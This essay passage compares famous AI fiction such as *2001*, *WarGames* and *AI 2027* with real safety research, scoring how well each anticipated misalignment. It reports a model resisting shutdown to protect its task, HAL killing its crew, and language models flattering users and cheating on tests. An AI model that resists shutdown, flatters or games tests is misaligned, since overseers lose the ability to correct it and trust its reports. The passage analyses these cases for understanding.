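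Researchers also disagree about whether this is the danger that *2001* made famous. The DeepMind team called it a risk of accidents and reserved the word "misalignment" for a model with an agenda of its own. It still counts as misalignment if the word is defined by what makers and users intended. One commenter on their work argued that a model only has to notice that it cannot finish a task once someone switches it off, which is true of nearly every task, and does not need to value its own survival. One of the researchers replied that the experiment showed only a model protecting the task at hand, which is different from a general habit of self-preservation.

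The commenter's argument matters more for future systems, because more capable systems will notice more ways people could get in their way. In the novel, HAL reasons much like this when it decides to kill the crew.

Good's 1965 condition that an ultraintelligent machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it has also lasted well. Good saw, before any computer could hold a conversation, that control was a separate problem from intelligence. Anthropic now sets a similar condition for its own work, writing that alignment and security have to mature faster than its models' abilities.

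Good argued in a scientific paper that machines could design better machines, but *2001* leaves this argument out. Of the six works, only *AI 2027* shows AIs designing their successors. *2001* also leaves out HAL's conflicting orders, so people who recognise HAL in today's research must have learned about them elsewhere. Hindsight also helps them, because writers have imagined so many ways for computers to go wrong that some were bound to resemble what real computers later did.

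### Whether advice made the stories more accurate

Almost every story has deception, resistance and human blunders, so the fairest score counts only the three features on which the works differ. A work gets one point if its machine goes wrong because of faulty instructions or training, one if the machine has a misdirected goal rather than malice, and one if consciousness plays no part.

| Work | Expert input | Points out of three |
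|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Authorship | 3 |
| *WarGames* | Check on plausibility | 3 |
| *2001* | Help with the design of the machine | 1 for the film, 2 for the novel |
| *Ex Machina* | Check on plausibility | 0 |
| *Dead Reckoning* | None known | 0 |
| *The Terminator* | None known | 0 |

The two works without known advisers have two of the three lowest scores, but the third belongs to *Ex Machina*, whose adviser was a professor of cognitive robotics. If chance alone decided which two of the six works lacked advisers, both would be among the three lowest one time in five, which is too often for this result to count as evidence that advice helps.

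The production records weaken the connection further, since no adviser is known to have suggested HAL's conflicting orders or WOPR's confusion of a game with a war. *AI 2027* is the only story in which experts certainly supplied the features that earned the points. Kokotajlo's team also had a big advantage over Clarke, who had to imagine a misaligned computer, because by 2025 researchers had already found language models flattering users and cheating on tests.

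Six famous works are a poor sample. The cartoon *WALL-E*, which is not among them, would outscore *Ex Machina* because of its autopilot. Anyone scoring the works in 2026 also knows what real agents did and can choose features that suit a favourite film. Counting human form or a lust for power, for example, would change the totals.

A proper test would have people score every film about AI from several decades without knowing which ones had advisers. Researchers would have to choose the features to score in advance and compare the films with incidents that happened after the scoring. Even then, the models in those incidents would probably have been trained on text about the films, which could have influenced their behaviour.
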